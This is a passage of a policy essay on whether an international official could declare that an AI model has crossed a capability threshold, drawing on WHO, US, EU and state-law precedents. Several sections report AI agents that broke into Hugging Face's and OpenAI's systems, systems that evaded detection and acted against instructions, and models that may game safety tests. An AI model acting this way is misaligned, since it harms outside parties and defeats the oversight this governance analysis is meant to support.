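UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a much broader power in 2021, an Emergency Platform for "complex global shocks". The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* describes these as sudden catastrophes with wide effects that states cannot handle alone. The United Nations said in a 2023 policy brief that the Platform would be a set of protocols used when needed, not a permanent organisation. The Secretary-General would direct it, releasing existing resources and dividing the work among governments, UN agencies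 and others, according to the Stimson Center (2024).

The Platform was supposed to convene automatically, but someone would still have had to decide that a shock had occurred. Guterres wanted states to give the Secretary-General standing authority to make that decision, so that they would not have to negotiate during a crisis.

States did not give the Secretary-General this power. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, they asked him only to consult them on ways to strengthen the UN's response. At the end of June 2025, four years after the first proposal, UN officials were still preparing for those consultations. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)* reports that they had set up an internal task team and written a short paper that mapped existing mechanisms, defined terms and set out a plan for approaching member states.

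The public objections to the Pact do not show who weakened this part of it. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment with support from Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua. Russia complained of secretive negotiations and a breach of states' sovereignty and equality, according to IISD's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024), and 143 countries voted against the change. Those complaints concerned the whole Pact, and the Platform's authority had already been removed from the text. Other governments, which were happy to adopt the Pact, must therefore have been content with the removal.

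A likely reason is that Guterres asked for authority over almost any kind of disaster. The WHO power covers only risks to public health, and governments agreed to it after SARS. A power to declare that an AI system has crossed an agreed threshold would be closer in scope to the WHO's, so it should be easier for governments to accept. However, the two main developer states would have more to lose from such a declaration than from a meeting about a flood.

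### American emergencies that rarely end

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was a reform. Senators had found four old emergencies still in force, including one that President Truman declared in 1950. Congress ended them and wrote new rules for later ones. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* lists three safeguards:

- An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it.
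- A majority in both chambers of Congress could end it at any time, without the president's signature.
- Congress would consider every six months whether to end it.

The safeguards have done little. POGO, a watchdog group, counts more than 40 emergencies in force, the oldest from 1979, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a higher number. Presidents can renew an emergency every year without anyone else's approval, so the expiry date ends an emergency only if the president doesn't renew it.

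The six-month reviews soon stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) records that a Senate committee reviewed the 1979 emergency over Iran twice in 1980 and saw no need to end it. The researchers found no public record of Congress discussing whether to end any emergency in the next 25 years. The Act requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote", but if they don't meet, the emergency continues and Congress faces no penalty.

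In 1983 the Supreme Court weakened the remaining safeguard, Congress's power to end an emergency by vote. It ruled that Congress could not overrule a president by a vote that was not sent to him to sign. Congress changed the Act in 1985, so a resolution to end an emergency now goes to the president, who can veto it. Charles Mathias, the senator behind the change, argued that Congress could express its view and its power fully by either method. A simple majority can still express Congress's view, but it can no longer end an emergency if the president vetoes the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 of 100 senators can keep an emergency in force.

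By February 2025 members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. That resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, about a month before President Biden planned to end it. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

In February 2026 the House passed a resolution to end one of Trump's newer emergencies (US House of Representatives, *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*, 2026). The vote was 219 to 211 (USQuery, *HJRES-72*), and the Senate sent the measure to a committee the next day. If every member voted, the House would need 290 votes to override a veto.

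The War Powers Act of 1973 had a similar result. In June 2026 both chambers voted to direct Trump to withdraw American forces from the war with Iran, the first time they had jointly done so since the act passed (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The White House said the vote had "no significance" (ABC News, 2026, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*). The vote expressed Congress's view but could not force the president to act.

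The problem is somewhat smaller than the number of emergencies suggests. Many support economic sanctions that most lawmakers probably want to keep, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that favours reform, thinks sanctions powers need separate treatment. But easy renewal may encourage presidents to declare more emergencies. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) argues that Trump has used emergency powers more than any predecessor, and quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

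### Lapse or continue

Reformers want to reverse the rule. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes the ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A 2025 version published by the US Congress allows 20 days on which the chambers are sitting, which can take much longer than 20 calendar days. Lawmakers were still drafting the US House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026) in June 2026. Under all these versions, a president could still declare an emergency at once but would need a majority in Congress to continue it, whereas opponents now need two-thirds to end it.

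Under each of the existing procedures below, the measure generally stays in force during any review. The procedures differ more in what happens if the reviewers do nothing.

| Power | Who acts, and how fast | Who can start a review | If the reviewers do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a drug to a schedule | Commission on Narcotic Drugs, with no deadline | Any party, within 90 days | The controls continue |
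| Provisional drug control | The same Commission, before WHO has reported | Unclear | The controls continue until the Commission decides on WHO's finding |
| IMF emergency loan | The Board, 48 to 72 hours after receiving the documents | The IMF, within one or two months | The borrower keeps what it has received |
| IMF pandemic procedure | The managing director, then the Board | The Board, at any time | The procedure lapses after three months |
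| African health emergency | Africa CDC, a day after WHO in 2026 | No clear right | The emergency probably continues |
| US national emergency | The president, immediately | Any member of Congress | The emergency continues if the president renews it each year |

Reviewers often do nothing, because they are busy or divided, or because the matter has left the news. Supporters of a measure that continues by default can therefore keep it by preventing a decision, and opponents of one that lapses by default can end it the same way. The choice of default depends on whether wrongly keeping the measure or wrongly ending it would do more harm. Lapse is the safer default for a measure that takes away people's liberty or livelihoods, but it is the riskier one for a precaution that burdens people little and guards against a danger that may outlast public attention.

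Who can renew an emergency measure also matters, because an expiry date is a much stronger restraint when somebody other than the issuer must approve the renewal. American emergencies and WHO's temporary recommendations both have expiry dates, yet some have continued for more than a decade because the official who issued them could extend them. The IMF's pandemic procedure, which only the Board could extend, lasted six months. That is only one case, and the IMF had less reason to keep a faster timetable than a president has to keep new powers.

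### Rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that emergency powers should get harder to extend over time. After a terrorist attack, the president could act alone for a week or two while the legislature debated. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

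Agreement is easy to get in the first weeks, when people are frightened and the facts are unclear. Under Ackerman's rule, agreement becomes harder to get as the shock fades, so an emergency continues only if almost everyone, including the president's opponents, is still convinced of the danger. A president who expects to need their votes in a few months also has a reason to share evidence with them from the start. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency once and each later extension needs 60%.

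Support for an emergency can fall before the danger does. A minority of just over 20% could then end an emergency that was still necessary, or demand something unrelated in return for its votes. If the 197 parties to WHO's health regulations all voted under Ackerman's rule, an extension would need 119 votes at the 60% stage and 158 at the 80% stage. By then 40 states, perhaps those least exposed to the disease, could end the emergency. Ackerman designed the rule for powers such as detaining people without ordinary evidence, where a false alarm does grave harm to individuals, and it suits a duty to report test results much less well.

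An official could also avoid the higher majorities by letting one emergency lapse and declaring another on the same facts. WHO's long-running polio measures raise a similar problem. Any rule that makes emergencies lapse needs to treat a repeated declaration as a renewal unless the official can present new evidence.

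## What differs when the event is a jump in AI capability

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are designed for a danger that becomes visible when people fall sick, often in a country that needs outside help, and that usually passes. A jump in AI capability starts inside a company, in a country that can easily refuse help, and the new capability persists.

### How quickly capabilities grow

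METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish, which it estimates as the time a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) calculated in January that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By October its estimate of the doubling time was 129 days, with a likely range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

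The table applies the 129-day figure to some intervals from WHO's rules and record.

| Interval | Days | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on consulting an event state that disagrees | 2 | 1% |
| First alert to declaration, Bundibugyo Ebola, 2026 | 12 | 7% |
| Median wait for a declaration | 62 | 40% |
| Life of a set of temporary recommendations | about 91 | 63% |
| Wait for a declaration, Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | 138 | 110% |
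| Wait for a declaration, Ebola in the eastern DRC, 2019 | 350 | about 560% |

A delay of days would matter little as measured by METR's time horizon, but a delay like the one in 2019 would leave officials judging a system that others had long surpassed. METR's range allows anything from about a fivefold to a tenfold increase in task length over that longer delay. Task length also isn't a direct measure of danger, since a model could become able to help with a biological weapon without any unusual rise in its time horizon.

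Average rates of progress also obscure individual jumps. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into a single index. The best score has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. The first four models to set a record after that date came out 96, 104 and 16 days apart. The fourth, OpenAI's o3, beat the previous record by 2.4 points, or about two months' progress at the average rate. The margins of error for neighbouring models overlap, so the size of any one jump is uncertain.

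Leading models now rarely stay in front for long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a record run at the top of the index. On 26 June 2026, METR published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and six weeks later OpenAI announced test results for its next model, Astra.

AI progress may also be speeding up. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark scores behind this estimate gave a figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate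 falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). If the speed has doubled, the median WHO wait of 62 days would allow roughly as much progress as four months used to.

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Officials and committees don't speed up in the same way, so an emergency timetable that looks adequate when states agree on it may be too slow a few years later.

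Outside measurement is already falling behind AI models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may have no figure for some time after a model's release, or may skip the model entirely. The newest models now fail few of its test tasks. The longest time horizon in April 2026 was roughly 17 hours, and Globaia notes that METR considers anything above 16 hours less reliable. An official who waited for METR to confirm a jump might get no measurement.

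### Models that outsiders have not seen

These intervals start at a model's release, but the model exists for some time before then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable, which it calls Model 2, was available only inside the company and was slightly stronger overall than its Mythos 5. Anyone relying on the public version of the report therefore learned about Model 2 around a month late, and only because Anthropic chose to include it. The report also lists, among the limits of its assessment, the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

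A model can do harm before its release. Thieves can copy it, and its developer may give it access to sensitive systems or use it to build a stronger successor. One of the OpenAI models that took part in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was internal to the company. An official whose power began at release could not have acted on that model in time.

The closest case so far to a declared threshold crossing also concerned an unreleased model. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of Astra's development after the model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI controlled every step, from writing the threshold to choosing the precautions. It deserves some credit for publishing a result it could have kept quiet. But other governments had no part in the decision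 and no means of checking it, and the same would have been true if OpenAI had decided that Astra fell just short of the threshold.

### Evidence in the hands of the developer

During the Ebola outbreak of 2026, scientists in Kinshasa and Uganda found the virus that the first tests in Bunia had missed. They could do this because there were patients in several places and blood samples can be transported. But outsiders can check a developer's tests of an unreleased AI model only if the developer gives them access.

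METR's October 2026 review illustrates what an invited outsider can establish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), three METR researchers considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

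Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

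This is like a foreign health ministry being told by a neighbour that an outbreak is small, on the basis of a file that one trusted doctor had read but could not check against the patients. Also, if the risk was low because the models were weak, a capability jump removes the main reason for thinking it low.

METR learned much more when it had more access. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the November assessment of the pace of progress, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Lorica points out that they still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, and an international official would face it too, because publishing the full grounds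 for a declaration might help other companies reach the same capability.

Drawing on the same visit, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, and could not reach a firmer conclusion about the threshold despite having close access for most of that time.

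*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how close such judgements can be. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Anthropic had to decide whether such a figure counts as two, because no further test would settle that.

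Anthropic can also change its own thresholds. Since its previous risk report, it had updated those for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Thresholds do need revising as knowledge improves, but a government reporting an outbreak cannot first rewrite the questions in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations.

More access may still not be enough. Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the July break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Good scores may only mean that a model has learned to do well on the tests. Her argument is weaker for abilities that evaluators can observe directly, such as breaking into a computer network, so a treaty could start with those.

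AI companies have begun to give outside assessors more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. This is a real improvement on the terms of the earlier reviews, but the arrangement is between a company and an American nonprofit, and it gives foreign governments no rights.

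### Who learned of the July 2026 incident, and when

AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems without permission, and the incident shows how information spreads when something goes wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 11 July. The Decoder dates the incident from 9 July, when the agents were already misbehaving inside OpenAI's test.

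| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents begin attacking Hugging Face | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly | 10 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | 16 |
| 29 July | Outside investigators start work at OpenAI | 18 |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it will slow its model development | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their findings | 46 |
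| 30 September | METR's president testifies to a US Senate subcommittee | 81 |

OpenAI's staff must have recognised the attack during the ten days before the company's public statement on 21 July, when other governments could read about it. Some governments may have heard privately before then, but no international rule like the 24-hour duty to notify WHO required OpenAI or the United States to tell them. Any reports required by national laws would have gone mainly to domestic authorities.

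Ten days is not bad by the standards of disease outbreaks, and a company that wanted to hide the incident could probably have taken longer. But the attack was over within about two days, so nobody outside the two companies could have helped to stop it. In this case, a fast public declaration would have been useful mostly as a warning to other developers running similar tests.

The outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July and excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It could also redact non-public information. METR says the company was forthcoming and supplied more data when asked. But three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the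 analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Health officials face a similar problem, because travel bans like those that followed South Africa's prompt report of Omicron may discourage countries from reporting new variants.

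According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a proper investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. No foreign government has any of these rights. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, on the day the reports came out, that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. At the end of September, U.S. senators could at least question witnesses at a hearing in the company's home country (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), but legislators in Barbados could not have compelled anyone from OpenAI to attend.

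### When the event state is a superpower

In most WHO emergencies, the country where the event occurred has been poorer than many of the countries watching it. In 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reason to fear closed borders and lost trade, but it also needed money, staff and an experimental vaccine. Neither it nor Uganda objected to a declaration, so Tedros could take the quickest route to declaring one.

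For frontier AI, the event state would usually be the United States or China. Neither needs an international body's money, and each wants to stay ahead of the other. A declaration could frighten a leading company's customers and give foreign governments grounds for restricting its products. The company's home government would probably object, which would rule out the quickest route under a copy of the WHO procedure.

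An objection from the developer state would trigger the 48-hour consultation and then a committee hearing, and a determined official could get through both in a week. The larger problem is access to evidence. If a small country disputes that it has a health emergency, WHO may lose a few days, but it can still use reports from the country's doctors and from neighbours with imported cases. A developer state that objects may also decline to pass on test results or admit inspectors, leaving the official with very little to put before the committee, and perhaps no case to decide.

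The WHO's bargain also depends on governments being on different sides of it at different times. Uganda may have a health emergency one year and be worried about a neighbour's the next, so it has reasons to want rules that are fair to both. As long as the United States and China lead in AI, nearly every declaration would concern one of them, while about 190 other governments could support strict rules without burdening their own companies. A developer state could object that it would be agreeing to duties that nobody else has to bear.

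Rivalry might soften this a little. Each country would like to know when the other's companies have crossed a threshold, and might accept scrutiny at home in return. But rivalry could equally lead each to press for declarations against the other's systems and dismiss those against its own as political.

A developer state would not always object, either. Officials worried about a company at home might welcome an outside finding, and the Senate hearing on the July incident was titled "Rogue AI", which suggests little wish to protect OpenAI. Some companies might not mind, because a finding that a model is dangerously capable also certifies its capability, which could interest investors. It could also interest foreign spies and rival developers. An Ebola declaration has no such appeal, so anyone designing the AI version would have to consider what the announcement advertises.

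It may not even be clear which country is the event state. A company in one country can run its model in a second country's data centre, and the model can damage a bank in a third. The event state could be where the developer built the model or where the harm occurs. On the second reading, Barbados could sometimes qualify, and the developer state would no longer be the only government the official must consult.

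### What can still be undone

An AI model that hasn't been released is far easier to stop than a virus. OpenAI's own decision was enough to pause parts of Astra's development. After release, a company that runs the model on its own computers can still cut off access, but it can't take back the code, advice or stolen data that users have already obtained.

Once someone publishes or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, remove its safeguards and make more copies. No order from a company, a government or an international official will reach everyone who has a copy. A declaration can then only prompt defensive measures, such as fixing vulnerable software or checking who is ordering dangerous biological materials.

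A late WHO declaration still has value because responders can break chains of infection at any stage, but a declaration about an AI model loses much of its value once the model's weights are public. This is a strong argument for letting an official act on incomplete evidence before release. If the official were wrong, the developer would lose some weeks of sales and perhaps its lead over a rival. Those losses are serious, but money could mostly repair them. The argument works only if false alarms are fairly rare, because governments would learn to ignore an official who raised one before every major release.

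### When an AI emergency would end

Uganda's Ebola outbreak ended in August 2026, when the chains of infection had stopped, but an AI capability doesn't end this way. OpenAI classified Astra as critical in cybersecurity, yet Mowshowitz noted that August in *AI #181* that the model was still on track for a wide release. OpenAI has since released it. Astra didn't need to become less capable first. OpenAI presumably concluded that its safeguards had become good enough.

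The crossing of a threshold and the emergency that follows need separate treatment. The crossing is a fact about what somebody has built and generally stays true, while the emergency is a gap between what the system can do and how well people can protect themselves, which can close. The WHO's test for ending an emergency is whether the event still meets the definition. If states copied that test and defined the event as a crossed threshold, the emergency would never end. It would also spread to later models from other companies, since they would meet the definition too. Within a year or two the declaration could cover most of the industry and provide no new information. Temporary measures for polio are in their thirteenth year, which shows how comfortable officials can become with a prolonged emergency.

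An official could properly withdraw a finding that a threshold had been crossed if the tests behind it turned out to be wrong. Deleting the model would be a weaker reason, because its developer would still know how to rebuild it and competitors might soon build something similar. Officials would be most tempted to raise the threshold, which would end the emergency without making anyone safer.

Closing the gap is the better test, but it needs evidence that the precautions work, and outside evidence of that is thin. METR's reviewers accepted in October that risk was low largely because Anthropic's models were limited, and they had much less confidence in its safeguards. On that evidence, a committee could not responsibly have ended an emergency over a more capable model just because the developer had added protections.

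### Differences of degree

Someone who has worked on outbreaks might reply that these problems are familiar. Governments also hide outbreaks, tests go wrong and data come late. In January 2020 China, a great power, at first gave the Emergency Committee too little information about the outbreak there, and Tedros still declared an emergency.

The reply is also persuasive about how emergencies end. COVID-19 never went away, and nobody could recall the virus, yet Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023. An AI emergency could likewise end once people had adapted to a danger that remained. METR's difficulty with 1.97 and 2 also resembles the committee's difficulty in deciding whether an outbreak is "extraordinary".

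The comparison with disease outbreaks is weaker on evidence before release. By 30 January 2020 the committee no longer had to depend on China for evidence, because more countries had found cases. A virus crosses borders whether or not a government reports it, and larger outbreaks are harder to conceal. Outsiders can also get evidence about an AI model after its release, when they can test it, or after an incident with a victim who can speak about it, as Hugging Face did two days before the investigators arrived at OpenAI. But a model that stays on its developer's computers and causes no incident may give outsiders no sign that it exists, however capable it becomes.

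## Who can declare an AI threshold crossed now, and what has been proposed

The European Union comes closest to being able to declare that an AI model has crossed a threshold. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model as posing "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra legal duties. California requires developers to report some dangerous incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. UN bodies can assess and discuss AI but have no authority to declare a threshold crossed. Several groups have proposed going further than these existing arrangements.

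### How the European Union classifies a model

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission can therefore classify a model built by a US or Chinese company without the agreement of that company's government. Its authority comes from controlling access to a market of about 450 million people, so a developer that stayed out of that market could mostly ignore the Commission.

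A model usually enters the category because of the amount of computation used to train it. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished, a degree of warning that health authorities rarely get of an outbreak.

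Computation is easy to count, but it measures the work that went into a model, not what the model can do. A company might use a lot of computation on a mediocre model, or find a better training method that makes a model much more capable without using more. The Act allows for both cases. A developer can argue, with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the category if the Commission is not convinced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

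### Experts who can raise the alarm unasked

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, for which it has recruited 60 independent experts. Under the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert, with facts and reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of the panel must agree, which means at least 31 votes if all 60 places are filled.

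The EU's panel can act without an invitation, but WHO's Emergency Committee meets only when the Director-General convenes it, which took 136 days during the West African Ebola epidemic. Recital 163 of the EU AI Act adds that the panel's members should have a way to ask the European Commission to require documents from a developer.

An alert may still be slow, because 31 experts could struggle to agree on a suspicion based on partial evidence. The Commission also doesn't have to act on an alert. Under Article 90 it "may" use its powers to assess the matter, after informing a board of national representatives, and the article sets no deadline.

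### What follows, and how a developer can object

The developer of a model in the category must evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can demand information and test a model itself. In a serious case, it can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

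These duties are binding, whereas a WHO declaration leads only to advice. But a developer that meets them can keep selling a model in the category.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. This procedure lets a developer argue that circumstances have changed, but not that the original designation was wrong. The Commission decides whether to carry out the reassessment, and it reviews its own decision.

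To get an outside review, the developer would have to ask the EU's courts to annul the designation, which would normally stay in force while the judges considered the case. An EU government can also bring such a case, without showing that the decision affects it. WHO's procedure contains nothing comparable. A government outside the EU would find it much harder to get a hearing. None of these routes suits someone who needs an answer within weeks.

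The EU category also works poorly as an emergency signal. The leading models have probably all passed 10^25 operations, and a model already in the category cannot enter it again. When OpenAI found in August 2026 that Astra had crossed its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the Commission had no higher status to declare. If Astra was already in the category, the Act would have required OpenAI to deal with the added risk, but other countries would have learned nothing from the classification. WHO's member states faced a similar problem in 2020 and responded by adding a second tier.

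### How the EU has used its powers so far

The Commission does not seem to have announced any designation against a developer's wishes, or any alert from the panel. The panel's experts took up their posts only in June 2026, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, so it already treats some models as part of that category. It did so either through the presumption and the developers' own notifications, or through decisions it has not publicised.

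The first serious test came when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, 90 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. When the panel met on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its early work on cyber risk, weapons and loss of control.

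The response took ninety days, longer than the median wait for a WHO declaration, and consisted only of questions. But the panel was a month old when the attack happened and could hardly have done much better. A company also has to take such questions more seriously from a regulator than from a journalist or a foreign ministry.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers these events. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation has raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, thinks the existing rules are adequate for rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She is probably right about models that companies sell in Europe, because the duty to assess and reduce risks is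 broad. It is less clear that the rules are adequate for models that companies use only internally, because the Act applies to models placed on the market.

Most of the EU's 27 member states build no frontier AI, yet the Act gives them more influence over American models than almost any other country that builds none has. Their role in a designation is still limited, because the Commission informs the board of national representatives but does not ask for its consent. Countries outside the EU, such as Kenya or Barbados, would learn of a designation from the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish, which can leave out trade secrets.

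### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of frontier models to tell a state agency about certain dangers. Neither law authorises anyone to declare a threshold crossed. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The table compares both laws' deadlines with the EU's.

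| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model that has reached, or will reach, the computation threshold | Two weeks | European Commission |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
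| SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| SB 53 | A summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the agency in writing | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

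The quarterly summary is unusual because it covers models that a company has not released, so an agency better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes may learn about a dangerous model before any foreign government does. However, the summary relies on the company's own assessment and may arrive up to three months after a model suddenly improves.

How a law defines an incident matters more than how quickly it requires a report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that under both the EU AI Act and SB 53, developers mostly have to report an incident only after it has caused harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The developer would know about the theft but might never learn what the thieves did with the model, and by the time it could link the theft to the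 harm, a warning would be of little use.

Gomez and colleagues find only one exception in SB 53, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. OpenAI might have had to report the July break-in on that ground. But the law exempts behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, so lawyers could argue either way. Even if the duty applied, the law allows 15 days to report, and OpenAI told the public after ten.

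Countries that do not develop advanced AI have no part in either scheme. California's agency can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not require it to tell other countries. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the agency must publish an anonymised annual summary, which will help researchers but come too late for a ministry that needs to protect its country's banks.

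### What the UN can do

The UN's scientific panel has 40 members and publishes an annual report that is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel works from existing research and cannot demand test results from a company. The Global Dialogue meets once a year, and any member state can speak there. Both bodies treat Barbados and the United States as equals, but neither has a procedure for a danger that appears between its annual reports or meetings.

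Individual experts can still give warnings. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. His warning attracted attention but had no consequences under any rule, much like Tedros's description of COVID-19 as a pandemic in March 2020.

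In November, António Guterres said states could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua reports. The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

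These requests do not include an official who could declare a threshold crossed. Guterres may have judged that states would refuse, as they refused him standing authority over the Emergency Platform. Common testing methods would have to come first anyway, because an official cannot make a credible finding without an agreed way to measure the danger. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to guide the framework through most of its one-year timetable.

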